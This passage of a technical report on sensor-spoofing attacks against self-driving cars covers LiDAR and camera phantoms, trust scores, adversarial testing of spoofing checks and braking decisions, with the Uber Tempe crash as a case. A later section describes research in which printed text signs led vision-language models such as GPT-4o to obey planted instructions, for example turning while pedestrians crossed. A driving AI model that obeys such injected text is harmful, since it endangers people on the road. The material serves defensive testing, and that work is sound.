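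The frustum attack worked against all eight systems in the study, five of which combine camera and LiDAR. In simulations of seven of the systems on KITTI, another public collection of driving recordings, nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away was vulnerable to a phantom. A car counted as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked, so a well-prepared attacker could achieve this rate, but a single attempt would succeed less often.

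The attack can also make a detector misplace or miss a real object. In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 genuine LiDAR points. The attack added 20 false points about seven metres behind it, and the detector reported the car at the false location. At a range of 35 metres, placing the false points at a suitable distance could hide half of the vehicles from every simulated system except EPNET.

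Existing checks did poorly. LIFE is a check that compares camera and LiDAR data. Hallyburton and colleagues argue from its design that it would miss these phantoms, because it compares the data in the flat image, where the false points are in the right place. The occlusion check missed 92% to 100% of successful attacks. Shadow-Catcher caught more, but with the four fusion algorithms it also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. The team had to rebuild Shadow-Catcher from its published description and ran it on detectors' output instead of exact object positions, which partly explains why it performed worse than its developers had reported.

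The occlusion check also introduced a new vulnerability. An attacker can add false points behind a real vehicle so that laser beams appear to have passed through it, which makes the check reject the vehicle. In simulation, this attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against vehicles 50 metres away.

### Following a phantom from scan to scan

Comparing detections across several scans filters out brief errors. Suppose a detector accepts a phantom in 10% of scans and misses a real object in 2%, with each scan independent of the others. If the car requires a detection in at least four of five scans, it accepts only 0.05% of the phantoms and rejects 0.4% of the real objects. At ten scans a second, the decision takes up to half a second. A steady projection gets through because it appears in every scan.

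Trackers add a test of movement. They predict where an object should be next and discard a detection that is too far from the prediction. A common rule, for movement in one direction, accepts a detection if

|*z*| < 2.58*σ*,

where *z* is its distance from the prediction and *σ* the expected error. This keeps 99% of correct detections if the errors follow a normal distribution. With *σ* at half a metre, the tracker allows a deviation of 1.3 metres each time, so an attacker can move a phantom gradually without triggering a rejection.

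Hallyburton and colleagues simulated this with a tracker that received five detections a second. One second of false data made a car ahead that was keeping pace with the victim appear to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. In another simulation, the attack created ten false detections in two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision about one second later. The team also altered recorded sensor data for Baidu's Apollo software, which responded with emergency braking.

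The physical tests were more limited, using the older VLP-16 with both the sensor and the attack device stationary. Sato and colleagues later kept a phantom wall in place in front of a moving car. But both attacks depend on predictable timing, so randomising it should stop them.

### When the camera and LiDAR report the same phantom

A frustum attack needs a real car so that it can place a fake object in front of or behind it. *Cross-Modal Phantom*, published in April 2026, examines an attack that creates matching camera and LiDAR data for an object that doesn't exist.

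The researchers added a phantom car to 200 KITTI scenes and a phantom pedestrian to another 200, at distances of 20 to 40 metres. Each phantom consisted of a picture in the camera image and a cluster of LiDAR points that lined up with it. A phantom counted as accepted if the detector gave it the right label, a confidence score above 0.5 and a box that overlapped the intended position. The detector accepted 176 cars and 166 pedestrians, or 85.5% of the 400 phantoms.

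The study's main limit is that the researchers inserted these results digitally and built no physical attack. On a road, both false signals would have to arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other and stay aligned as the car moved and the light changed. The experiment also didn't test anything beyond the detector, and Zhang and colleagues point out that fooling one component doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will react dangerously.

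It is also unclear whether the camera image affected the results. The detector in *Cross-Modal Phantom* was PointPillars, which used only LiDAR data when Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *PointPillars*. Hallyburton and colleagues also classify it as LiDAR-only. *Cross-Modal Phantom* calls its pre-trained model an early-fusion pipeline and describes a step that attaches visual features to the LiDAR points. But a standard PointPillars model has no input for such features and would have to be retrained to use them, and the study describes no such training.

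The researchers could have settled the question by inserting only the pictures, then only the LiDAR points, and comparing the results with those for both together, but they report no such test. They took the phantoms from real objects in other KITTI scenes, so a LiDAR-only detector might well have accepted a similar share. The 85.5% therefore doesn't measure how well fusion resists a coordinated attack.

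The accepted pedestrian phantoms also scored close to the 0.5 confidence threshold. Half of the 166 scored 0.56 or lower, so raising the threshold to 0.56 would have rejected about 80 of them. It would also have rejected some real pedestrians, but the study doesn't include a count.

The threat itself remains plausible. As the voting table shows, fooling two of three sensors defeats every rule except unanimity.

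### Comparing distance and speed

A check against frustum attacks has to compare distances, because the directions already match. In the example with 20 false points, a radar would still measure the real car at about 25 metres, while the LiDAR detection would place it at 32. In the cruise-control example, the radar's Doppler measurement would show that the car ahead was keeping pace. Both discrepancies should be large enough for an ordinary automotive radar to detect, though Hallyburton and colleagues didn't test radar.

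Without a radar, the camera can roughly estimate an object's distance from its apparent size. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 72 pixels at 25 metres. To span the same 72 pixels at 32 metres, it would have to be 2.3 metres wide, which is implausible for a car. A phantom only three metres behind the car would imply a width of 2 metres and could pass, so an attacker can avoid this check by moving the object a shorter distance.

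### Trust scores

When two sensors disagree, the fusion software gives more weight to the one with the higher trust score, which measures how well a sensor's recent data matched the rest of the evidence. The score is needed because the comparison alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

*CONClave* (2024) describes a system for vehicles that share their detections. The system scores each participant on whether it should have detected an object and whether it measured the object as accurately as expected. If a car should be accurate to half a metre but is typically two metres off, its error is four times larger than expected. The system also limits how much inaccuracy a participant may claim, because an attacker could otherwise declare his sensors so poor that no false report would count against him.

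In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) estimate trust in each participant as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and update it with new data. Their software also estimates each participant's field of view, so that it doesn't penalise a car for missing something behind a building. They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. It scores vehicles or other participants, but a team could apply the same principle to the sensors of one car.

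The choice of how much history to include matters. Take a simple score,

(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2),

where *a* is the number of scans in which a sensor agreed with the others and *b* the number in which it didn't. After 98 agreements and no contradictions, the score is 0.99. Five contradictory scans reduce it only to 0.94, although five false detections were enough to mislead the tracker in the cruise-control example. If the score covers only the last ten scans, the same five contradictions reduce it to 0.5. A short history therefore responds in time, but a few scans of low sun in the camera would have the same effect as an attack.

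### Radar or thermal as a third witness

A third sensor helps identify which sensor is wrong, unless the attacker has fooled it too. When the camera and LiDAR both detect a pedestrian, radar can serve as the third sensor, but it may also miss a real person because its resolution is coarse and the human body returns a weak echo.

A thermal camera gives stronger evidence about people, because a projected pedestrian is no warmer than the asphalt. In a test in *Seeing is Deceiving*, the spot where a LiDAR detected a phantom vehicle was also no warmer than its surroundings. But a car that has been parked overnight may be no warmer than the road, so the driving software shouldn't dismiss a vehicle just because it isn't warm.

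Attackers can also fool thermal cameras. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reviews real-world tests in which detectors missed pedestrians up to 100% of the time and accepted false obstacles in 91% of attempts. In the same research, attacks reduced the detection score for pedestrians by roughly 50% with thermal images alone and 45% when software combined thermal and ordinary images. In another experiment, a board of light bulbs costing about $5 reduced a thermal detector's precision by 34.5%.

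The risk is greatest at night, when the ordinary camera may capture little. If the fusion software then relies on the thermal camera alone, a false heat source can determine the result. A better rule would treat the dark camera image as weak evidence and still require support from the LiDAR or radar.

### Reports from other vehicles and the roadside

A camera-only Cybercab may be able to get an independent distance measurement only from another vehicle or a roadside unit with its own sensors. Miroslav Pajic, who worked on the frustum attack, suggests in Duke University's *WARNING* that nearby cars share some of their data, because a physical attack is unlikely to affect many cars at once. Nassi and colleagues expect communication between vehicles to limit phantom attacks but not end them.

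The value of another car's report depends on that car's position and sensors. Ten camera-only cars in a queue may all see the same projected pedestrian from nearly the same angle, so their agreement adds little. A car coming the other way or one with LiDAR could provide better evidence. A report of no pedestrian is useful only if the car had a clear view of the spot.

Sharing data between cars also spreads mistakes. *PHANTOM* describes simulations in which road art fooled a car's detector, and the car then sent false emergency messages to others. The peak age of information, which measures how old the latest safety data becomes before an update arrives, rose by between 68% and 89%. Digital signatures wouldn't filter out these messages, because a genuine car sent them.

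A false report that the road is clear is more dangerous than a false warning. Suppose a Cybercab dismisses a pedestrian if two other cars report an empty road, and each car wrongly reports an empty road for 5% of real pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the Cybercab dismisses 0.25% of the real pedestrians for whom it receives two reports. An attacker who can make one transmitter pose as two cars can make the Cybercab dismiss any pedestrian he chooses. Authentication can prevent attackers from posing as extra cars, but a hacked roadside unit would still have valid credentials and could mislead every car that passes.

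## Testing a check against an attacker who knows it

PercepGuard and pulse fingerprinting both did well against the attacks they were first tested on, but attacks designed to evade them largely succeeded. A fleet team has to find such weaknesses before it releases a check. It also has to measure how often the check rejects real objects, which takes a different kind of test.

### From recordings to public roads

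The easiest test to run replays recorded drives through the car's software with an attack inserted into the data. The team can run thousands of scenes overnight, repeat them for every new version and compare each scene with and without the phantom. The result depends on how realistic the inserted phantom is. If it has sharp edges or colours that no projector could produce, the check may learn to recognise those and then fail on the road. A recording also can't respond to the software's decisions. If the software brakes, the next frame still shows the view from a car that kept going. A driving simulator solves this problem but replaces the real images with computed ones.

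Bench tests direct the attack at the real sensor in a laboratory. They capture effects that inserted data usually leaves out, such as reflections inside the lens or a saturated LiDAR receiver. They also show whether the check finishes in time on the car's own processor. But the sensor stands still, so a bench test can't assess a check that relies on the car's movement, such as the one that tracks a pedestrian's calculated height.

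Small robot cars are an inexpensive way to test attacks on a moving vehicle. Those in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* drove at one to two metres per second with a single camera and no sensor fusion. Each run lasted 13 seconds, including eight seconds under attack. Such runs can show that projected lane lines affect the steering of a simple system, but not what a production car would do, because its software has more stages that may filter out the error or amplify it.

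In a closed-track test, the complete car drives at realistic speed towards a projection or a dummy, and the team measures whether and when it brakes. The drawback is that only a small number of runs is practical. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove production cars past 14 signs three times each, which took more than two hours per car. They decided against 30 runs per sign because the daylight would have changed too much during the test.

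The last stage is shadow mode, in which cars in service record the new check's decisions without acting on them. This exposes the check to real objects that nobody thought to put on a test track. People need to review only the objects that the check would have rejected. At one rejection per million objects, a fleet that meets ten million objects a day would produce ten recordings a day. Shadow mode reveals very little about accepted phantoms, though, because attacks on public roads are rare. It also can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the check's decision.

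### What zero errors prove

A check that makes no mistakes in a test can still have a substantial error rate. Suppose it rejects a share *p* of real objects, and the test contains *n* independent real objects. The probability of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

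The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

GhostBusters rejected no real signs in its test set of 5,108 images. If these were independent pictures of real signs, the upper bound on the rate at which it rejects real signs would be 0.059%. The true bound is higher, because some of the images show phantoms and a dashcam films the same sign in many frames. If half the images showed real signs and each sign appeared in 20 of them, the set would contain about 128 different real signs, and the bound would be 2.3%. Both bounds also assume that Nassi and colleagues fixed the threshold before the test, which they didn't do.

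Showing that a check rejects fewer than 1 in 10 million real objects requires testing it on about 30 million independent real objects without an error. No test track can supply that many. A fleet that encounters 10 million objects a day would need three days if every encounter were independent, but it would take longer in practice because the cars pass many of the same signs and parked vehicles every day.

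A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need 47 million objects to reach the same conclusion. If the team changes the check to correct the error, it has a new check and has to start counting again. It also has to start again after any later update that could alter the check's decisions.

A low average error rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. If one real object in a million is a person lying on the road, a sample of 30 million objects contains only about 30 such people. Even if the check accepts all 30, it could still reject about 10% of people in that position.

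### Letting testers attack the check

The 3/*n* rule works for real objects because nobody picks the objects in ordinary traffic to defeat the check. But if one phantom design in a thousand passes, an adaptive attacker can search for it and then use it every time.

The test therefore has to include this search. The testers receive the check's code, its trained networks and its threshold. They then look for the attack *a* that maximises

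P(the detector reports the object and *s*(*a*) ≤ *τ*),

where *s* and *τ* are again the suspicion score and the rejection threshold. The attack has to satisfy both conditions at once, because a pattern that gets a low suspicion score is useless if the detector no longer sees a pedestrian in it. The testers should consider only attacks that real equipment could produce.

Testers should also look for ways to make the check reject a real object, as Hallyburton and colleagues did with the occlusion check for LiDAR. A check that flags unusual brightness might similarly reject a pedestrian whom an attacker has lit up, which would let the attacker use a defence against phantoms to carry out a removal attack.

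Published attacks can't replace this search, because most of them were designed to fool a detector that had no check behind it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which used text on signs to mislead vision-language models, shows how much a search can add. In a simulated task where a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, an earlier method that generated its text in one attempt made GPT-4o choose the wrong roof 6% of the time. When the researchers tried many wordings and colours and kept the ones that worked, the success rate rose to 73%. A team that had tested only the earlier method would have thought the model fairly safe.

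Testers need to design an attack on one set of scenes and measure it on another. When Burbano and colleagues tailored the text to a single scene, it worked 84% of the time there but only 48% in new scenes. Text designed for several scenes at once worked 73% of the time in those scenes and 71% in new ones. Measuring an attack only on the scenes used to design it can therefore make a check look weaker than it is.

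A poor search has the opposite effect. Many search methods calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. That calculation may be impossible when the check includes a step such as optical flow, but trial and error might still find an attack, so testers should try both. They should also vary the attack's timing, since Zhang and colleagues describe a projection attack that switches on only in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors.

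A failed search for weaknesses doesn't prove that the check has none, because testers with more time or other methods might find one. The test record should therefore state how long the testers searched, what they knew and how well their best attack worked. The test should still include old attacks, because pranksters can copy them from a video and an update might make one effective again.

### How laboratory results can mislead

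*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. One success doesn't show how many other systems are vulnerable, so Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published methods that hide a traffic sign from a detector with printed patches, which target the same sign-recognition software as projections do.

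The researchers didn't have access to that software, so they designed the patches on two publicly available detectors and tried them on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations of patch, car and sign. In the original papers, patches designed on one detector had fooled others 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, two of the 30 combinations succeeded (6.7%).

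The original results also poorly predicted how individual methods would perform. One method with a reported success rate of 89.8% failed on all four cars, while another with a reported rate of 18.9% made one car miss a stop sign on every run.

Each combination had only three runs, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. Zero successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. The tests are good evidence that the published rates don't apply to production cars, but they don't prove that any particular car is safe.

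Wang and colleagues then showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position.

This makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to create. Divide the approach to a sign into *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise it. If the attack succeeds in stretch *j* with probability *f*ⱼ, independently of the other stretches, then

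P(real sign stays hidden) = *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₘ

P(false sign enters memory) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ).

If an attacker has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, they hide a real sign only 3% of the time but get a false one into memory 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used this model to recalculate the success of the three hiding methods at 25 to 35 miles per hour, assuming that the attacker knows the detector:

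| Hiding method | Average success across distances | Success after allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that creates false signs. Its average success rate across distances was about a third of the hiding version's. With memory taken into account, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as the hiding version. These calculations are based on research detectors and assume the stretches are independent. If a patch that works in one stretch tends to work in the next, hiding a sign is easier than the table indicates.

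Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the cars either. The only car that didn't retain signs still recognised the stop sign in all six attacks on it, and the car that missed stop signs was one of those that did retain them.

A phantom sign may have to pass a spoofing check only once to enter the car's memory. If a check catches 99% of phantom signs in each of five stretches of an approach, and its errors are independent, 4.9% of the phantoms will still enter memory. The team should therefore count errors per approach instead of per frame, and test whether the software deletes a remembered sign when the check later rejects it.

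Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in research on other attacks. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation they reviewed, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Many researchers also build their own test system by connecting a detector, a tracker and a prediction program. Apollo also smooths the measured paths of objects and may make no prediction for an object that is moving too slowly. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out can therefore work on a research system and fail on Apollo.

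*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites another example, in which attacks caused detection errors more than 70% of the time but didn't change the behaviour of the complete driving system.

A small error can also have a larger effect than a detector test suggests. In recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track for the motorcycle. This track was too short for the prediction program, so the vehicle no longer had a predicted path. A test that counted only missing objects would have missed this error, because the detector still reported an object there.

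Zhang and colleagues used three connected research programs for this experiment, so the experiment has the same limitation they criticise in other studies. A fleet team can avoid this by running its tests on the complete software from its own cars.

### Real objects that look fake

Ordinary traffic contains too few of the real objects that a check is most likely to reject, so the team should collect them in a regression set, a fixed collection of tests that every new version must pass. The table lists objects to start with, based on how the checks work.

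| Real object | Why a check might reject it | Check most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing beside a poster of people | The surroundings suggest a picture | Context or vision-language check |
| Person in reflective clothing at night | Headlights make the clothing unusually bright | Light |
| Person lying on the road | The body is low and long, like a picture on asphalt | Calculated height |
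| Flat speed-limit sign on a tunnel wall | The sign doesn't shift against its background | Depth |
| Electronic speed-limit sign | The sign gives off light | Light |
| Cyclist | LiDAR beams pass through the gaps in the bicycle | Occlusion |
| Person behind the glass of a bus shelter | The person appears behind a flat surface, as a reflection would | Mirror check |
| Car parked overnight | The car is no warmer than the road | Thermal |

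Each test should be a recording several seconds long with data from all the car's sensors, so that tracking and memory affect the result as they would on the road. Some recordings should contain a phantom next to the real object. A check passes the poster test only if it accepts the real person and rejects the people in the poster. Otherwise, developers could pass the whole set by switching the check off near posters.

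If a row of the table has 300 different examples and the check makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for that kind of object is 1%. This is far too high to justify letting the check overrule a pedestrian detector. The set is more useful for comparing versions. If the old version accepted a cyclist and the new one rejects the same cyclist, the team should stop the release and find out why.

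Suspicion scores can provide an earlier warning. If the rejection threshold is 0.9 and a person in a reflective vest scores 0.6 in one version and 0.85 in the next, the check still accepts the person but is much closer to wrongly rejecting them. The team should also withhold part of the set from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the check until it passes the known recordings without improving on other objects. Every real object that the check wrongly rejects in shadow mode should go into the set.

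### How an update can open a new route

An update can make a car vulnerable to something previously harmless. Conventional sign recognition looks for a limited number of known signs, so a placard with the words "PROCEED ONWARD" normally has no effect. A vision-language model can read the words and may follow them.

Burbano and colleagues tested this on DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model sees pictures from six cameras, answers questions about the scene and chooses what the car should do. They digitally inserted signs into recorded street scenes. With GPT-4o as the model, DriveLM chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of cases. The rate was almost the same for scenes the researchers hadn't used to design the signs. Without a sign, the model chose that action only 2.1% of the time in those scenes.

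In one scene, the model first chose to brake for pedestrians. After the researchers added a sign with an instruction to turn left, it chose to turn while people were crossing, even though it still recognised them as pedestrians.

The signs had less effect on InternVL2.5, a smaller model. In new scenes, they raised the share of decisions that matched the attacker's goal from 33% to 51%. Burbano and colleagues think the difference arises because GPT-4o reads text better. If they are right, an update that helps a car read better could also make this attack more effective.

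The researchers also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% with a sign on the other robot. In one answer, it mentioned the risk of a collision but concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe.

The 81.8% doesn't predict how often the attack would succeed on a production car. The DriveLM test used recorded images, so no car moved in response to the model's decisions, and the physical test used only a small robot. Both models were general-purpose products not specially trained for driving. The attacker also knew the instructions given to the model and could test signs on it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' review doesn't provide an estimate either, because it excludes driving systems built on such models.

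Fleet teams may still have to deal with this attack. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. A team could also introduce the weakness by using a vision-language model to check for spoofing, because text next to a phantom might cause the model to classify the scene as normal. Burbano and colleagues didn't test this, so the team would have to test it before release.

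Testers need to search through wordings, colours, positions and languages rather than try a few homemade signs. In one of the study's examples, a sign saying "Proceed" had no effect on DriveLM, but the same word in different colours made it drive on. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

Removing all text from the images before the model receives them would prevent the attack, but the car then couldn't read a road worker's handwritten sign. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign isn't practical on a public street either. A team that wants its cars to read such signs can still block a release if testers find any text that changes the car's decision to stop for a person in its path.

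## Deciding what the vehicle does when a check fires

Even a well-tested check sometimes raises an alarm about a real pedestrian. The car then has about a second to choose between braking, slowing and driving on, without knowing whether anyone is there. The right choice depends on how likely the object is to be real given the alarm, and on how much harm each response would do if it were wrong. The calculations below use illustrative numbers, except for the check's error rates, which come from the GhostBusters test.

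### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that attackers are responsible for 1 detection in 10 million. The fleet's check catches 99.4% of phantoms, as GhostBusters did. It rejects 0.059% of real objects, the upper bound that the 3/*n* rule gives if all the test images showed different real signs. The probability that an alarm concerns a phantom is then

*πq*/(*πq* + (1 − *π*)*r*),

where *π* is the share of detections that are phantoms, and *q* and *r* are again the shares of phantoms caught and of real objects rejected. The result is 0.017%, or about 1 alarm in 5,900, because real objects vastly outnumber phantoms.

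A fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's, might check 1,000 objects per car every day. The fleet would encounter a phantom once every two or three days but wrongly reject about 2,360 real objects every day.

Nobody has measured what share of detections are phantoms, so 1 in 10 million is an assumption. It is probably too high for malicious attacks alone, but accidental phantoms are more common. Even if 1 detection in 10,000 were a phantom of either kind, 86% of the alarms would still be triggered by real objects.

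Even if a second check of this quality also fires, and the two checks' errors are independent, the object is still real in 78% of cases at the original share of 1 in 10 million.

### Three responses and their costs

Suppose needless hard braking has a harm score of 1 and ignoring a real object has a score of 1,000. The car can also slow gently, which does little harm if the object is a phantom but may not prevent a collision if it is real.

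| Response | Cost if the object is a phantom | Cost if the object is real |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 0.1 | 20 |
| Ignore the object | 0 | 1,000 |

If *p* is the probability that the object is real after the alarm, the expected costs are

brake hard: 1 − *p*

slow gently: 0.1(1 − *p*) + 20*p*

ignore: 1,000*p*.

Hard braking is better than slowing when 0.9(1 − *p*) < 20*p*, or when *p* exceeds about 4.3%. Slowing is better than ignoring the object when 0.1(1 − *p*) < 980*p*, or when *p* exceeds about 0.01%. The car should therefore brake hard above 4.3%, slow gently between 0.01% and 4.3%, and ignore the object below 0.01%.

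After an alarm in ordinary traffic, *p* is 99.98%, so the car should brake hard, as it would without the check. If the whole fleet follows this rule, its average loss from phantoms is 0.4 a day. Slowing at every alarm would bring a loss of about 47,000 a day, and ignoring every flagged object would bring one of about 2.4 million. These totals assume that the car has to respond to every object it judges. If only one object in a hundred is in its path, all three fall by a factor of 100, so their order stays the same.

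The choice of costs hardly affects which response is better here. Slowing would become the better response only if needless hard braking cost about 119,000, or 119 times as much as ignoring a real object.

A more accurate check could change this result, but at this share of phantoms, an alarm would justify slowing only if the check rejected at most about 4.5 real objects in a billion. To confirm that rate, the team would have to test about 670 million different real objects without an error, which would take this fleet more than five months of driving.

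Until then, the check is more useful for finding phantoms than for controlling the brakes. A handful of reviewers can watch the recordings of all 2,360 daily alarms, which takes 39 hours of work a day at one minute each, and the team learns where phantoms occur.

### A place with known phantoms

Suppose the reviewers look at 200 pedestrians that cars detected at one street corner at night and find that 20 were projections, so 1 detection in 10 there is a phantom. When the same check fires at that corner, there is now only a 0.5% chance that the pedestrian is real. The expected loss is 0.99 for hard braking, 0.21 for slowing and 5.3 for ignoring the detection, so the car should slow. If the check doesn't fire, the pedestrian is almost certainly real and the car brakes as usual.

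At these error rates, an alarm justifies slowing when more than about 1 in 77 detections is a phantom, and justifies ignoring the object only when more than 85% of detections are phantoms.

The result depends heavily on how often the check rejects real people at that corner. If the rate is 2.3%, the less favourable bound for GhostBusters, there is still a 17% chance that the pedestrian is real when the check fires, and the car should brake hard. Slowing is the better choice only if the rate is below about 0.5%. By the 3/*n* rule, the team can establish this by testing the check on about 600 different real pedestrians without an error, which is realistic on a test track. The pedestrians have to resemble those at the corner, with similar clothing and in similar light.

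Removing "ignore" from the car's options would be sensible. Compared with slowing, it saves at most 0.1 per alarm, and it is better only when the chance of a real object is below 1 in 10,000, which a team can hardly verify for a particular street. An attacker could also project people onto the same crossing every night, raising the share of phantoms until the cars learned to drive through anyone the check flagged there. Without the "ignore" option, the cars would still slow down at the crossing. The fleet operator can limit the manipulation further by applying the local rule only to the hours and type of object in the recordings, and by letting it expire after a few days.

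### What gentle slowing gains

Slowing also gives the checks more time. In the earlier example, the projected pedestrian is 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 18 miles per hour. If hard braking slows the car at 7 m/s² and gentle slowing at 2 m/s², a car that holds its speed can wait 1.3 seconds before it has to brake hard to stop in time. A car that slows gently from the start can wait 2.7 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about 80 frames in that time instead of 39, so a check that needs seven or ten frames can run several times.

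The response can therefore change as evidence arrives. The car begins to slow when the check fires. It brakes hard if the next frames indicate that the pedestrian is real, or if it reaches the last safe moment for braking and still can't tell. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so a real car has slightly less time than these figures show.

The benefit shrinks at higher speeds. When the car is travelling at 62 miles per hour and the object is 80 metres ahead, gentle slowing extends the time to decide from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds. If the car kept slowing gently and never braked hard, it would reach the object at about 48 miles per hour, compared with about 5 in the slower example.

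### A lorry behind, or a faster road

The costs depend on the road and the traffic. A lorry close behind makes hard braking dangerous whether or not the pedestrian is real, so the table gives hard braking a cost of 10 in both cases. Needless braking is riskier on a fast road than in town, but gentle slowing also protects a real pedestrian much less there.

| Situation | Hard braking: phantom, real | Gentle slowing: phantom, real | Brake hard if the chance of a real object exceeds | Ignoring is cheapest only below |
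|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 1, 0 | 0.1, 20 | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| City street, lorry close behind | 10, 10 | 0.1, 20 | 50% | 0.01% |
| Fast road | 5, 0 | 0.2, 400 | 1.2% | 0.03% |

The lorry raises the threshold for hard braking from 4.3% to about 50%. This makes no difference in ordinary traffic, because an object that triggers an alarm is nearly always real and hitting it is worse than the risk from behind. It matters where phantoms are frequent and the evidence is mixed. On the fast road, slowing instead of braking hard for a real pedestrian does more harm than in town, and so does braking needlessly. The first increase in harm outweighs the second, so the car should brake hard on weaker evidence than in town.

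The risks of braking change again if the self-driving vehicle is itself a lorry. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking press, describes a US inquiry into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle on the road, some coming to a complete stop in the travel lane. The inquiry began in May 2023 and is still open. In the same article, Lewie Pugh of a truckers' association points out that a tanker full of liquid has to stop differently from a van trailer loaded with paper towels. A company that runs self-driving lorries would have to weigh the risk of hard braking separately for each type of load.

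### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company was concerned about false alarms.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds, it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

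The one-second delay then began. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't warn the operator when the delay started, and she was looking down towards her phone. When the delay ended, the software was designed to brake at its permitted maximum only if that would prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the car began to slow gradually. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

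In the cost model, the delay amounts to ignoring the object for a second. If the only alternative is hard braking, ignoring the object is right only when the chance that it is real is below 0.1%. Uber relied on its operator to make the delay safer. If an operator takes over in time in 95% of emergencies, the average cost of ignoring a real object falls from 1,000 to 50, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%. If the operator isn't watching, the cost is 1,000 again, but the software still behaves as if it were 50. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it when the automation rarely fails.

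The delay was only part of the problem. Because of the changing labels, most of the available time had already passed before it began. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit but without the delay, the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 miles per hour, or in the low twenties with the higher limit that Uber adopted later.

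After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it. It also allowed the car to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show whether false alarms would have increased at 45.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In a reconstruction on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

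A spoofing check that treats changing labels as a sign of an attack would probably have flagged the woman in Tempe, whose label changed many times. Waiting for a check to finish before braking would also cause the same kind of delay as in Tempe. Twelve frames at 30 per second take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 44 miles per hour travels almost eight metres. The car should start to slow while the check is still running, and the check should have no control over a separate emergency-braking system.

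### Tesla's needless braking

Needless braking can also be a safety defect. In October 2021, Tesla recalled cars because a software release could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, Tesla's mandatory filing with the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA), attributes the fault to a communication error. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles, and Tesla corrected the error with an over-the-air update, according to Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021*.

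The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* reports that when the cars woke from certain standby modes, a chip in a low-power state lost its connection, and the software then calculated inconsistent speeds for the objects around the car. A check for implausible motion might well have fired in these cars, although nobody was attacking them. An alarm can therefore result from a phantom, a fault in the car, or an error in the check, and the first response has to be safe in all three cases.

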